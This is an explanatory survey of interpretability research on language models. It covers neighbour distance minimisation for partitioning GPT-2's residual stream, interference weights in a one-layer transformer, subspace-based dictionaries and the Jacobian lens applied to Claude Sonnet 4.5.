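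The idea was tested on a small network trained to compress 40 features into 12 dimensions and reconstruct them. The features formed two groups of 20. In each example, each group had a 75% chance of containing one active feature and otherwise had none. After training, features from different groups were orthogonal, features within a group overlapped, and the network reconstructed all but 5.9% of the variation. The separation weakened when each group was empty 75% of the time, because features from different groups were then seldom active together. It also depended on the number of dimensions available. With four groups in 10 dimensions, two of the groups shared directions.

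### Why the right cut brings neighbours closer

Huang and Hahn illustrate their method in a three-dimensional space with two groups of features. One group has three features in the x–y plane, and the other has two along the z axis. Every data point is the sum of one feature from each group.

If we cut the space into the x–y plane and the z axis, the points' projections onto the plane fall on three lines. If we cut it into the x–z plane and the y axis instead, the projections onto the plane spread over an area, because the two groups vary independently. Points on a few lines lie closer together than points spread over an area. With 1,000 points, the average distance to the nearest neighbour is about 0.0015 on three lines of length 1, but about 0.016 in a square with sides of length 1. The projections onto the remaining axis form a line either way, so the first cut, which is the correct one,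 gives a much smaller total distance.

A second justification doesn't need exclusive groups. Entropy, written H, measures how spread out a variable is, and statisticians can estimate it from the distances between nearest neighbours. The total dependence among S subspaces is

C = H(subspace 1) + … + H(subspace S) − H(whole stream).

Rotating the stream doesn't change the last term, so any rotation that lowers the entropies of the subspaces also makes them less dependent on one another. This holds only approximately in practice, because the entropy estimate uses the logarithms of the distances, while the method minimises the distances themselves.

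### The algorithm

Huang and Hahn call the method neighbour distance minimisation (NDM). It learns an orthogonal matrix R, which can rotate and reflect the stream, and cuts the rotated vector into blocks of coordinates. Each block is a subspace of the original stream. The procedure for GPT-2 small is as follows:

1. Rotate the activations with R and cut them into 24 blocks of 32 dimensions.
2. For each activation in a batch, find its nearest neighbour within each block, searching about 410,000 other activations.
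3. Adjust R by gradient descent to shorten these distances.
4. At intervals, estimate the mutual information between each pair of blocks, which measures how much one block reveals about the other. Divide it by the pair's total number of dimensions, and merge pairs that exceed a threshold.
5. Continue until no pair exceeds the threshold.

If h is an activation and (Rh)ₛ is its part in block s, the quantity to minimise is

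(1/N) Σₙ Σₛ ‖(Rhₙ)ₛ − (Rhₘ)ₛ‖,

where hₘ is the nearest neighbour of hₙ within that block. The neighbour can be a different activation in each block. One may share the previous token, for example, and another the topic.

On the toy network with 40 features, the algorithm started with blocks of two dimensions and ended with two blocks of six, each containing one feature group. The network used only five dimensions per group, but merging blocks of two can't produce a block of five. In larger toy networks, with up to 400 features in 64 dimensions, the result was close to the true partition but not exact, mainly because gradient descent sometimes got stuck.

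### Five tests in GPT-2 small

Huang and Hahn tested the method on circuits in GPT-2 small that earlier researchers had mapped. Four of the tests come from the IOI task, and the fifth uses sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where the model should favour endings above 32. For each test, they patched one subspace at a time from a sentence that differed in the relevant information, and measured how much the answer changed. If the method has found the model's variables, one subspace should have most of the effect.

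They measured this concentration with the Gini coefficient, which economists use for income inequality. If patching subspace i has effect Δᵢ, then

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |Δᵢ − Δⱼ| / (2S Σᵢ Δᵢ).

G is 0 if all S subspaces have the same effect and (S − 1)/S if a single subspace has the entire effect. In the year test, patching one 64-dimensional subspace lowered the probability of a valid year by 29.7 percentage points, and the next largest effect was 5.4 points, which gives a G of 0.72. From examples like this, Huang and Hahn judge values above 0.6 to be good.

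A partition could score well by putting nearly everything into one large subspace, or by concentrating most of the variance in a few directions. The coefficient was therefore also computed after dividing each effect by the subspace's number of dimensions, and again after dividing it by the subspace's variance. The strongest baseline clusters the directions of a sparse autoencoder and builds a subspace from each cluster.

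| Information patched | NDM, raw effect | NDM, per dimension | NDM, per variance | Clusters, raw effect | Clusters, per dimension | Clusters, per variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token, layer 4 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.44 | 0.60 |
| Repeated name's position, layer 6 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.61 | 0.41 | 0.67 |
| Repeated name's position, layer 8 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.38 | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.54 |
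| Repeated name's identity, layer 8 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.31 | 0.54 |
| Starting year, layer 9 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Average | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.42 | 0.59 |

NDM averages 0.71 over all 15 scores, compared with 0.56 for the clusters, 0.21 for a random rotation, and at most 0.38 for partitions based on principal components. But the clusters concentrate the raw effect better in both layer 8 tests, and their average for raw effects is almost the same as NDM's. NDM's lead comes from the adjusted scores, especially the per-dimension score, which suggests that the clusters place much of the information in large subspaces.

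The previous-token result is the clearest. Patching one subspace reduced the difference between the two names' scores by 3.60, and no other subspace reduced it by more than 0.03. For the repeated name's position in layer 8, a 32-dimensional subspace had an effect of 2.31, and the next one had an effect of 0.78. Nearly all activations in the 32-dimensional subspace point the same way, and they are very long at the token that marks the end of a text. This makes the variance large, which probably explains why the subspace's effect falls to 0.38 when divided by its variance.

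The average of 0.71 is somewhat inflated because Huang and Hahn tried 24 combinations of settings, with averages from 0.52 to 0.71, and reported the one that did best on these same tests. They also chose the best settings for the clusters. The average fell to 0.61 when they trained on activations from OpenWebText, which resembles GPT-2's own training data. The pitfalls of subspace patching described earlier apply here too.

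### Reading a subspace

To find out what a subspace encodes, Huang and Hahn project an activation onto it and search about 1.2 million other activations for those whose projections point in nearly the same direction. The subspace probably encodes whatever the texts that produced these matching activations have in common.

They applied this to the word "a" in a passage about using a work "under a different licence". In one subspace of layer 4, the matches were other instances of "a". In another, they were tokens that came after "under". In a third, they were tokens at about the 118th position of their texts, and in a fourth, they came from passages about licences and permission. Each subspace's function stayed mostly the same for other words, as one would expect of variables.

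The full partition of layer 4 has 11 subspaces. Five of them, which together take up 512 of the stream's 768 dimensions, encode slightly different mixtures of the last few tokens. Four others each encode one variable: the previous token, the position, the topic, or whether the current token has appeared before. Huang and Hahn could not interpret the remaining two. A subspace's function can also depend on the input. The repetition subspace marks repetition when a fairly uncommon token recurs, but otherwise encodes the current token. The model may use one subspace for both variables, or the method may have failed to separate them.

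In layer 9, the subspace that holds the starting year also holds the output of induction on ordinary text, so the model seems to solve the year task with a general-purpose variable for what followed the current token earlier in the text. Four of the 13 subspaces in this layer had no clear interpretation.

### Facts in the prompt and facts from training

The method also gave useful results in Qwen2.5-1.5B and Gemma-2-2B, which have about two billion parameters. No detailed circuits were available for comparison, so Huang and Hahn wrote prompts that contradict facts the models learned in training. One prompt states that Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in Literature and later asks the model to complete "Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in". The model can copy "Literature" from the prompt or recall "Physics" from training.

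They then made two altered versions of each prompt. In one, they replaced both mentions of Planck with an invented name, so the model could still copy from the prompt but could not use the fact it had learned about Planck. In the other, they replaced only the first mention, which broke the link to the statement in the prompt but still let the model recall the learned fact. They copied one subspace at a time from an altered prompt into the original run, at every token.

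The unmodified Qwen model gave the prompt's answer about 60% of the time. Copying a 256-dimensional subspace from the version with two invented names raised this to 100%, the same as copying the whole stream. Copying that subspace from the other version did not change how often the model gave the learned answer. A 64-dimensional subspace had the reverse effect, changing only the model's use of the prompt. Gemma also had subspaces with a strong effect in one case and almost none in the other. With simpler partitions, such as random rotations, the two effects tended to rise and fall together.

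This is good evidence that the two routes use different subspaces, at least in the layers tested. It doesn't show that one subspace stores learned facts and the other stores facts from the prompt. A subspace could also carry the name that the model looks up, or a signal that the name has occurred before.

In Qwen's 256-dimensional subspace, a first name alone matched other first names, but once the name was long enough to identify an economist, it matched other economists. A different subspace carried the field of the last person recognised, even at words such as "Prize". Huang and Hahn suggest that an MLP layer retrieves the fact and attention heads then copy it to later tokens, but they have not tested this.

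### Circuits built from subspaces

Feature circuits usually explain one prompt, because different features are active on each input. Huang and Hahn propose circuits made of subspaces instead. The partition into subspaces and the model's weights are the same for every input, so researchers could use them to work out which variables each head reads and writes.

The calculation is simple for a head's reading and writing matrices. Let Rₛ be the rows of R that belong to subspace s. For a value matrix W_V,

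‖W_V‖² = Σₛ ‖W_V Rₛᵀ‖².

The shares of a weight matrix's squared norm in each subspace add up to 100% because the subspaces are orthogonal and together span the stream. If 60% of a value matrix's squared norm falls in the 64-dimensional previous-token subspace, where chance would give 8%, the head is a candidate for moving previous-token information. The same calculation works for query, key and output matrices.

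Like virtual weights, such a circuit would show only possible connections. Each layer also has its own partition, so researchers would have to match subspaces across layers. The proposal is still a research plan, and the current partitions may be too coarse to carry it out.

### Partitions and feature dictionaries

Particular values are easier to read from a sparse autoencoder's dictionary than from a subspace. The dictionary might have one direction for "the previous token is John" and another for "the previous token is Mary", whereas a subspace has no ready-made list of values, so a researcher has to look up matching texts to read each one. But the dictionary doesn't show that "John" and "Mary" are alternatives. If a researcher added the "Mary" feature from another run, the stream would represent both names unless they also removed "John". Patching a previous-token subspace replaces one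 name with the other in a single step.

Dictionaries also vary between training runs. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on layer 7 of GPT-2, changing only the random seed. On average, a feature had about a 75% chance of having a match in another run, meaning a direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Some features almost never reappeared, but together these features spanned a similar subspace in each run. This suggests that the autoencoders found the same subspace but divided it into different features.

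The result only partly supports partitions. The reproducible features carried most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction, so the disagreement was mainly in less important directions. The unstable directions also had an effective rank of about 60% of the stream's width, far larger than any subspace NDM found in GPT-2.

A single feature that needs several dimensions is harder for a dictionary to represent. For example, language models can arrange the months in a ring, which needs two dimensions. If a dictionary can use only one direction at a time, with either sign, it needs 16 directions to approximate every point on a circle to within 10% of the radius, and 158 to get within 1%. If it can use two directions at once, two are enough to represent every point exactly. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (Dalili and Mahdavi, 2026)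 proves a general version. Under mild conditions, a dictionary that can use k directions at once for a feature with d dimensions, where k is less than d, needs at least on the order of (1/ε)^((d−k)/k) directions to reach relative error ε.

One proposed method uses a dictionary of small subspaces. Only a few are active at once, and they need not be orthogonal. In Mistral-7B, one such subspace contained the complete ring of months, while an ordinary autoencoder spread them over many directions. In GPT-2, the new dictionary also identified members of concept families more accurately from a few coordinates, but it reconstructed activations less well.

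Another alternative drops the assumption that a subspace has the same meaning everywhere. *From Directions to Regions* (Shafran, Ronen and colleagues, 2026) divides activations into as many as 32,000 overlapping regions, each with its own centre and 10 directions of variation. One region in Llama-3.1-8B covers uses of the word "National", and its directions distinguish their contexts. In tests of locating information in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B, this method did better than large sparse autoencoders and often came close to DAS, which needs supervision. It can describe curved structures that no single subspace captures, but it doesn't provide one fixed set of variables for a circuit.

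### Coarse blocks and right angles

NDM can only merge blocks, so it cannot find subspaces with fewer than 32 dimensions in GPT-2 small. The inhibition channels that Merullo and colleagues found in that model are one-dimensional. In Llama, *Arithmetic in the Wild* used DAS to find subspaces for the inputs and outputs of calendar calculations. Eight dimensions were enough for weekdays and months, and 14 to 16 for hours, so a 32-dimensional block could hold two to four such variables. Huang and Hahn expect finer partitions to need more computation, and suggest splitting large subspaces into smaller ones that depend more on each other.

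Requiring subspaces to be at right angles is a stronger assumption, because an orthogonal partition can use each dimension only once. Variables that overlap must share a block or lose part of their signal to another. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, measured how much this restriction reduces separation when the target properties are known. They trained three kinds of map to separate grammar from meaning in a language model, and content from artistic style in an image model. The first could only reorder coordinates, the second could rotate them, and the third could also change the angles between directions.

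They then checked whether nearest neighbours in each subspace shared the property intended for that subspace more often than nearest neighbours in the other subspace did. A score of 1 means that only neighbours in the intended subspace shared the property, and 0 means that neighbours in both subspaces shared it equally often.

| Property | Reordering only | Rotation | Any invertible map |
|---|---|---|---|
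| Grammar | 0.33 | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Meaning | 0.16 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Image content | 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.31 |
| Image style | 0.07 | 0.75 | 0.86 |

Requiring the subspaces to be at right angles reduced separation only slightly in the language model, but it removed more than half of the separation for content in the image model. The language result supports assuming right angles for two broad properties, but not for every variable in the stream. For example, Zhang and Marin-Llobet's timers had overlapping planes in language models.

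### What labels add

If researchers know which information they want, they can look for it directly. Tang, Jiang and colleagues (*In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning*, 2026) studied 34 relations, such as the one between countries and their capitals. They gave Llama-3-8B prompts with 12 examples of a relation and asked for one more answer. For comparison, they obscured the relation by corrupting the examples, for instance by shuffling the answers.

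To find the subspace, they placed the activations from layer 30 in the rows of a matrix H and a numerical code for the correct targets in the rows of Y. The cross-covariance HᵀY/n, where n is the number of prompts, shows which directions in the stream vary together with the targets. They applied singular value decomposition to it and kept the fewest directions that accounted for 98% of the squared singular values. This gave a subspace of 68 to 73 dimensions, out of the stream's 4,096. They then copied different parts of the stream from runs on intact prompts into runs on corrupted ones.

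| Part copied from the intact prompt | Accuracy | Share of lost accuracy restored |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40.0% | 0% |
| Whole stream | 65.5% | 98.1% |
| Learned subspace (73 dimensions) | 60.5% | 78.8% |
| Everything else (4,023 dimensions) | 40.0% | 0% |

In another experiment, Tang and colleagues copied activations from a prompt about a different relation. With the learned subspace, the model switched to the other relation's answer in 58.8% of cases. The rate was 2.3% with a random subspace of the same size and 3.3% with a subspace from an unrelated task, about the same as with no intervention.

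These controls show that the subspace is specific, but it is less clear what it encodes. Labels for 34 relations could produce at most 34 directions by this method, so a subspace of about 70 dimensions must also reflect other differences between the targets. The subspace may carry part of the answer as well as the task, because layer 30 is close to the model's output and copying the whole stream had almost no effect before layer 15. Tang and colleagues limit their claim to information that can restore the behaviour, and do not claim that the full circuit is low-dimensional.

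*Logical subspace in LLMs* (2026) describes a more demanding test, which deletes everything outside the chosen subspace. For a subspace with orthogonal directions in the columns of U, it replaces each activation h with

μ + UUᵀ(h − μ),

where μ is the average activation on neutral text. Training adjusts U so that the model's predictions on a chosen task stay as close as possible to the original ones. Repeating this for different numbers of dimensions shows how small the subspace can be before performance suffers. The method needs prompts for the task but no correct answers, so its supervision falls between that of NDM and that of Tang and colleagues.

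## Interference between connections in a one-layer model

After finding a model's features, researchers still have to work out how the model uses them. One approach is to calculate the virtual weight between every pair of features. A circuit read from these weights would describe the model in general, not just on one prompt. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, tested this idea at Anthropic on a one-layer transformer. Most of its virtual weights hardly affected its predictions, and some large ones made them worse.

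### Why a narrow stream creates unwanted connections

On the direct path from the current token to the prediction of the next one, the virtual weight between token i and token j is uⱼ·eᵢ, where eᵢ is the embedding of token i and uⱼ is the unembedding direction of token j. The model's vocabulary has 4,096 tokens, so there are 16.8 million of these weights. They all come from two matrices with 2.1 million parameters in total, so training can't set each weight separately.

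Suppose training strengthens the connection from token i to token j by adding a small multiple η of eᵢ to uⱼ. The weight from any other token k to j then changes by η(eₖ·eᵢ). If eᵢ and eₖ have length 1 and a cosine of 0.3, the weight from k changes by 30% as much as the weight from i, even if j never follows k. Researchers call the unwanted results interference weights, which Turner and colleagues define as connections through the stream that are irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour. They can arise even when researchers have identified every feature correctly.

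Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, demonstrated interference between connections in a network whose correct connections they knew. The network was trained to compute 128 outputs from 128 inputs after compressing the inputs to 16 dimensions. Only about 200 of the 16,384 possible connections belonged to the target computation. After training, the real weights and the interference weights overlapped in size, so no size cut-off could separate them. In a simpler version trained only to copy its inputs, two training runs with different random seeds produced similar real weights but unrelated interference weights.

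### From 2.9 million parameters to 331 million connections

Turner and colleagues wanted to find such weights in a model trained on real text, so they trained one on English and code. It has a 256-dimensional residual stream, four attention heads and an MLP layer with 1,024 neurons. They left out normalisation, so the paths through the model are exact matrix products between its nonlinear steps.

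Turner and colleagues replaced the MLP layer with a transcoder to get units that are easier to read than neurons. A transcoder is a network trained to predict a layer's output from its input while using only a few features at a time. Each feature reads the stream along one direction, becomes active if the result passes a threshold, and writes along another direction. Unlike a sparse autoencoder, a transcoder models what a layer computes, not just its activations. Their transcoder has 4,096 features. Its predictions are imperfect, so they added the error back separately to keep the model's output exact.

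They then multiplied out every path. The inputs are the 4,096 tokens and 1,024 positions, and each of the four heads has its own set of weights.

| Connection | Virtual weights |
|---|---|
| Input to next-token score | 21.0 million |
| Input to transcoder feature | 21.0 million |
| Transcoder feature to next-token score | 16.8 million |
| Input, through a head, to next-token score | 83.9 million |
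| Input, through a head, to transcoder feature | 83.9 million |
| Pair of inputs to attention score | 104.9 million |

The total is about 331 million, over 100 times the model's 2.9 million parameters.

### The connection from "IN" to "utions"

The training text includes capitalised titles of academic papers, and the model can complete the word ACETYLCHOLINE by predicting "E" after "IN". No single path through the model ranks "E" first. The top-scoring token is " Mrs" on the direct path, "ely" on the attention path and "ATION" on the MLP path, but all three paths give "E" a fairly high score. The largest direct weight from the token "IN" itself is to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data.

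Turner and colleagues used two measures to find out whether such a weight matters. The first, effectiveness, estimates how far the model's output distribution would move without the weight. It approximates the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure in nats of how much two probability distributions differ:

effectiveness = ½ E[Varₚ(a)].

Here a lists how much the weight adds to each token's score, Varₚ is the variance across tokens weighted by their predicted probabilities p, and E is the average over text. Adding the same amount to every score gives a variance of zero, as it should, because softmax ignores such a change. For a weight w that leads to a single token's score, the formula becomes

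effectiveness = ½ w² E[s² p(1 − p)],

where s is the activity of the source and p is now the probability of that one token. For a direct weight from "IN", s is 1 when the current token is "IN" and 0 otherwise.

Suppose one token in 1,000 is "IN". A weight of 1 from "IN" to a continuation with a probability of 0.1 has an effectiveness of 4.5 × 10⁻⁵. A weight of 2 from "IN" to a continuation with a probability of 0.00001 has an effectiveness of 2 × 10⁻⁸. The second weight is twice as large but over 2,000 times less effective, because the other paths already make its target very unlikely.

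Helpfulness, the second measure, is the average rise in loss when the weight is removed. A positive value means that the weight improves predictions, and a negative value means that it harms them. For a weight into a token's score, removing it changes the loss at each position by

ln(1 − p(1 − e⁻ˢʷ)) + sw·t,

where t is 1 if that token really comes next and 0 if it doesn't. For "IN" and "utions", t is always 0 when the source is active. Only the logarithm remains, and it is negative for any positive weight, so this weight can only do harm. The harm is small because p is small.

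The "utions" weight is about a thousandth as effective as the most effective weights from "IN". Sorting by effectiveness moves "T" to first place and "E" to second, and the other top continuations are also in capitals and plausibly pronounceable. Sorting by helpfulness gives much the same order at the top.

### Why training leaves harmful weights in place

Expanding the formula for small effects connects the two measures:

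helpfulness ≈ E[sw(t − p)] + effectiveness.

The first term depends on whether the model predicts the target too often or too rarely when the source is active. If training could adjust each virtual weight independently, it would bring this term to zero, and no weight would be harmful. But in a narrow stream, correcting one weight disturbs others, so some errors remain. Training also does little to correct a weight like the one to "utions", because the gradient on it is proportional to the tiny probability of its target.

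Turner and colleagues conclude that this weight is large because of sharing the stream, since nothing else would make it so. The explanation is convincing, but short training may also have contributed. Training covered only about 98 million tokens, and the loss was still falling when it stopped. A longer run and a wider stream would help separate the two causes.

### Large weights, small weights and inhibition

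Large virtual weights are sometimes the ones that matter. One transcoder feature responds to Chinese text, and its largest weights promote the East Asian full stop and the bytes that begin Chinese characters. These weights are very helpful, and sorting by effectiveness instead of size barely changes the list.

Another feature responds to the ends of words in European languages, especially French. Its largest weights connect it to tokens in Arabic script, and these weights are ineffective and harmful. Ranking the weights by effectiveness moves them down the list, but harmful weights are still mixed with helpful ones, because effectiveness measures the size of a weight's effect and not its direction.

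A third feature shows how the weights can suggest the wrong mechanism. It responds to newlines in repeated declarations in code, yet its largest positive inputs come from token positions. Its direct weight from the newline token is weak, and those from other whitespace tokens are strongly negative. The position inputs matter little because they reach the feature both directly and through attention, and the two contributions nearly cancel. The useful signal comes through attention to code tokens such as "public". This signal is similar for newlines and other whitespace, but the negative direct weights keep the feature from responding to other whitespace. Sorting the weights by effectiveness or helpfulness brings these inhibitory weights to the top.

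To check the pattern across the model, Turner and colleagues measured the helpfulness of 1,111 weights over a billion tokens, sampling from the whole range of effectiveness. The least effective weights had almost no effect on the loss, those in the middle of the range included both helpful and harmful ones, and the most effective were all helpful. Within each of the six groups, the most effective helpful weight was at least about ten times as effective as any harmful one. Size separated helpful weights from harmful ones much less consistently.

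### How much can be removed

Deleting weights in order from least to most effective tests how many the model needs. Removing 70% raised the loss on new text by 0.01 nats, which lowers the geometric mean probability of the correct token by about 1%. Removing 85% raised the loss by 0.07 nats. Deleting weights from smallest to largest instead raised the loss far more at every stage.

The larger cut still left about 50 million weights, 17 times the number of parameters in the original model. Keeping only 1% of the weights, roughly the original parameter count, severely damaged the predictions.

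A more precise measure may not do much better. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6% had positive average helpfulness. Some of these values could be noise, but tens of percent of the sample remained after Turner and colleagues excluded weights whose confidence interval included zero. Keeping every helpful weight would therefore leave tens of millions to interpret.

The weights contribute very unequally, however. An estimated 2.4% of them account for 90% of the total helpfulness, and 13.6% account for 99%. That 2.4% would be about 8 million weights, nearly three times the original parameter count, though a list that long might still be useful if each weight had a clear meaning. But these estimates add up the effects of removing one weight at a time, and removing many together can have a different effect.

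Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) addressed this in *Matryoshka attribution* by choosing weights jointly. They trained a score for each connection in a close copy of the 2025 toy network, so that keeping only the highest-scoring connections would give a low loss however many were kept. The best pruned network had a lower loss than the complete one, so the deleted weights had been harmful as a group. The same approach might improve on effectiveness in the language model. But the toy network's target had few connections by design, and nobody knows whether the language model's computation is equally sparse when described in tokens and transcoder features.

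Some weights that arise from overlap may also be useful. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) finds that when features tend to occur together, a network can arrange them so that their overlap improves reconstruction. If the same happens in the one-layer model, it could explain some of the many slightly helpful weights.

### What data must add

Researchers had already seen signs of interference in larger models. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) trained cross-layer transcoders on Claude 3.5 Haiku and an 18-layer research model. Each transcoder feature reads the stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The virtual weight between two features is then the dot product of the later feature's reading direction with the sum of everything the earlier feature writes before the layer where the later one reads.

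They calculated all the connections of 1,000 features and checked which pairs were ever active together in about 150 million tokens. Many virtual weights joined features that never were, including a significant share of the largest positive weights, those beyond the 99.9999th percentile. Turner and colleagues cite this as a result from Haiku, but the published count comes from the 18-layer model. The count is only suggestive, because the sample may have missed rare texts on which a connection is used.

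To filter out unused connections, Ameisen and colleagues multiplied each virtual weight by a measure of how often the two features were active together. Their preferred version, target-weighted expected residual attribution (TWERA), is

TWERA = V × E[aₛaₜ] / E[aₜ],

where V is the virtual weight and aₛ and aₜ are the activations of the source and target features. For a feature that promotes names of games, this removed many unrelated concepts from the top of the list. It also pushed some extremely small virtual weights to the top, so the result depended heavily on the activity statistics. *Circuit Insights* (2025) argues that this dependence on a dataset limits TWERA as a method based on weights.

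TWERA also misses inhibition. If one feature always prevents another from becoming active, the product aₛaₜ is always zero and the connection disappears from the list. Effectiveness avoids this by recalculating the target feature's activation with the weight removed. Suppose a feature needs an input of at least 1, and receives 1.5 from attention and −1 from a whitespace token. Its total input is 0.5, so it stays inactive. Without the negative weight, its activation would be 1.5, and effectiveness includes this difference.

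Another solution is to study a narrow task. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, and kept only the features active on at least 10 of them. Most of the virtual weights between these features made sense. For example, a feature for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 promoted answers that end in 5. The researchers still needed data to choose the features, but they could then read the connections from the weights alone.

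To tell whether a model uses a virtual weight, researchers need to know how often its source is active, whether its target is plausible at those moments, and what the other paths contribute. Needing this information partly defeats the purpose of reading weights, which was to describe the model on any input. A weight that is useless on the training text may also matter on unusual text. Olah and colleagues mention a hypothesis that interference weights help cause adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model fail. They suspect that real weights matter much more for alignment than interference weights do, but are not fully convinced.

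The amount of computation is another obstacle. Haiku's largest transcoder has 30 million features, which form hundreds of trillions of pairs. Turner and colleagues say their measures do not scale well to models of this size, except perhaps for connections that lead directly to the output.

### Would better units help?

Turner and colleagues think that the number of weights left after pruning reflects the choice of units more than the model. Suppose the model follows the rule that any token ending a word can precede any token beginning one. With 1,000 tokens of each kind, the rule takes a million token-to-token weights, all of which can be helpful. With one unit for "ends a word" and another for "begins a word", it takes 2,000 links to the tokens and one connection between the units. Pruning can't find this shorter description because it can only delete weights from the longer one.

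The transcoder could be improved too, since several of its features each respond to unrelated things. But the evidence that such features are better units than neurons is mixed. In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky and colleagues (2024) studied how GPT-2 completes a year with a later one. Transcoder features preserved performance better than neurons did when they kept fewer than 24 units in one MLP layer. More recently, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues found that circuits made of neurons were as sparse as circuits made of autoencoder features. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) describes a transcoder feature for the word "red" that has a cosine of 0.85 with a weighted sum of just four neurons. In any case, the transcoder's flaws can't explain the "utions" weight, since the direct path from tokens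 to predictions doesn't pass through the transcoder.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun et al., 2026) splits a model's weight matrices into rank-one parts. The parts must add up to the original weights, and the model must need only a few of them on any input. The model must also keep working when an adversary chooses which of the unneeded parts to remove. In a four-layer model with 67 million parameters, the method produced readable parts that span several attention heads. One query part responds strongly to verbs such as "is" and "seems", but usually matters only after words such as "it" or "there", when a matching key part is active. Turner and colleagues expect interference between these parts too, because the parts still pass information through the residual stream.

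Researchers can also prevent interference during training. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained models with most weights fixed at zero, so that each neuron has only a few connections. Gao notes in *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* that this guarantees connections without interference, but that the models take a great deal of compute to train. In *Sparsely-connected Cross-layer Transcoders*, Drori (2025) instead trained transcoders for an existing model, Pythia-70M, with a penalty on the number of connections. One feature, for capitalised words after "of", still had 169 inputs. Most of these were features for "of" in different contexts, where a single "of" feature would have been simpler.

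A small circuit with a low loss can also misrepresent how the original model works. In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, Drori (2026) pruned weight-sparse models to perform the nonsensical task of continuing a sentence with "when" if it named a woman and "is" if it named a man. About 30 units were enough for over 95% accuracy, although the original model had no reason to have learned this rule. Pruning had created a new computation out of existing parts. The toy network that Arora, Acharya and colleagues pruned needs to be checked for the same problem, since the drop in its loss doesn't prove that the remaining weights work as they did before.

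Turner and colleagues suggest using their two measures to recognise better units, which should let researchers discard the vast majority of connections as ineffective or harmful. But the percentage discarded can mislead. *SCALAR* (2025), a benchmark of how sparsely features connect, points out that adding inactive features makes a dictionary look sparser without simplifying anything. Counting only the remaining connections favours small dictionaries in which nearly everything connects to everything else.

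## Reading features at different depths: the Jacobian lens in Claude

A model can represent the same concept along different directions at different depths. A signal in the residual stream keeps its direction until a later layer cancels it, but a layer can read "spider" from one direction and write it, or something derived from it, along another. So a researcher who knows the direction for "spider" near the output can't assume that the same direction represents "spider" halfway through the model.

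### The logit lens and its successors

The logit lens makes exactly this assumption. It takes the stream h at any layer and applies the final normalisation and the unembedding matrix W_U, as if no layers remained:

logit lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(h)).

The result is a ranked list of tokens for each layer. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) summarises Belrose and colleagues' tests of the method. They found that the further apart two layers are, the more their stream vectors differ in which directions vary together. The readouts also favour certain tokens, are unreliable in early layers, and fail entirely on some models, such as BLOOM and OPT.

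Belrose and colleagues' remedy, the tuned lens, trains a matrix and a constant vector for each layer so that the readout matches the model's final prediction. Anthropic researchers introduced another approach in 2024, the crosscoder, which is a sparse autoencoder trained on several layers at once. Each feature has one activation but a separate direction for each layer, so its direction can change from layer to layer and it still counts as the same feature.

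In July 2026, Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, by Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues. The paper introduces the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which derives the correction from the model's own computation, and applies it mainly to Claude Sonnet 4.5.

### Averaging the effect of a small change

The J-lens measures how a small change in the stream at one layer would affect what the model says, now or later in the text:

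1. Run the model on a prompt and choose a layer and a token position. Calculate how a tiny change to the stream there would change the final stream at that position and every later one. For tiny changes the relationship is linear, so a matrix of derivatives, called a Jacobian, describes it.
2. Average these matrices over starting positions, later positions and 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each. This gives one matrix J per layer.
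3. To read an activation h, multiply it by J and then apply the usual last steps: lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(J h)).

In Sonnet 4.5, the researchers measured the effect on the stream just before the last block, because including that block sometimes made the readouts noisier.

The algebra shows what the logit lens leaves out. If a block adds f(h) to the stream and F is the matrix of derivatives of f, the block's Jacobian is I + F, where I is the identity matrix. Two blocks in a row give

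(I + F₂)(I + F₁) = I + F₁ + F₂ + F₂F₁.

The identity term is the direct path along the residual stream, and the other terms are paths through the later blocks. The logit lens keeps only the identity term.

Suppose a two-dimensional stream has (1, 0) as the output direction for "spider", but a middle layer represents the concept as h = (0, 2). A later layer adds the second coordinate to the first. At the middle layer, the logit lens gives "spider" a score of 0. The Jacobian J has rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), so J h is (2, 2), and the J-lens gives a score of 2 (ignoring normalisation).

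At each layer, a token's J-lens vector is its row of the product W_U J. In the example, the vector for "spider" is (1, 1). *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) shows that a small step along a token's J-lens vector raises that token's score more, on average across contexts, than an equal step in any other direction.

### One prompt through three lenses

Gurnee and colleagues compared the lenses on a two-step prompt. The answer is "red", and the unstated middle step is Mars. They number layers from 0 to 100, as a percentage of the model's depth.

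| Lens | Top tokens, from earlier to later layers |
|---|---|
| Jacobian | "color", then "Mars", then "red" |
| Logit | Fragments such as "vah" and "valea" below layer 58, then "Mars" and "red" |
| Tuned | "red" from layer 38 onwards |

The tuned lens shows the model's final answer rather than its intermediate steps because it is trained to predict the output. In early layers, its matrix hardly changed the stream, and almost all its advantage over the logit lens came from its constant vector, which is the same for every input.

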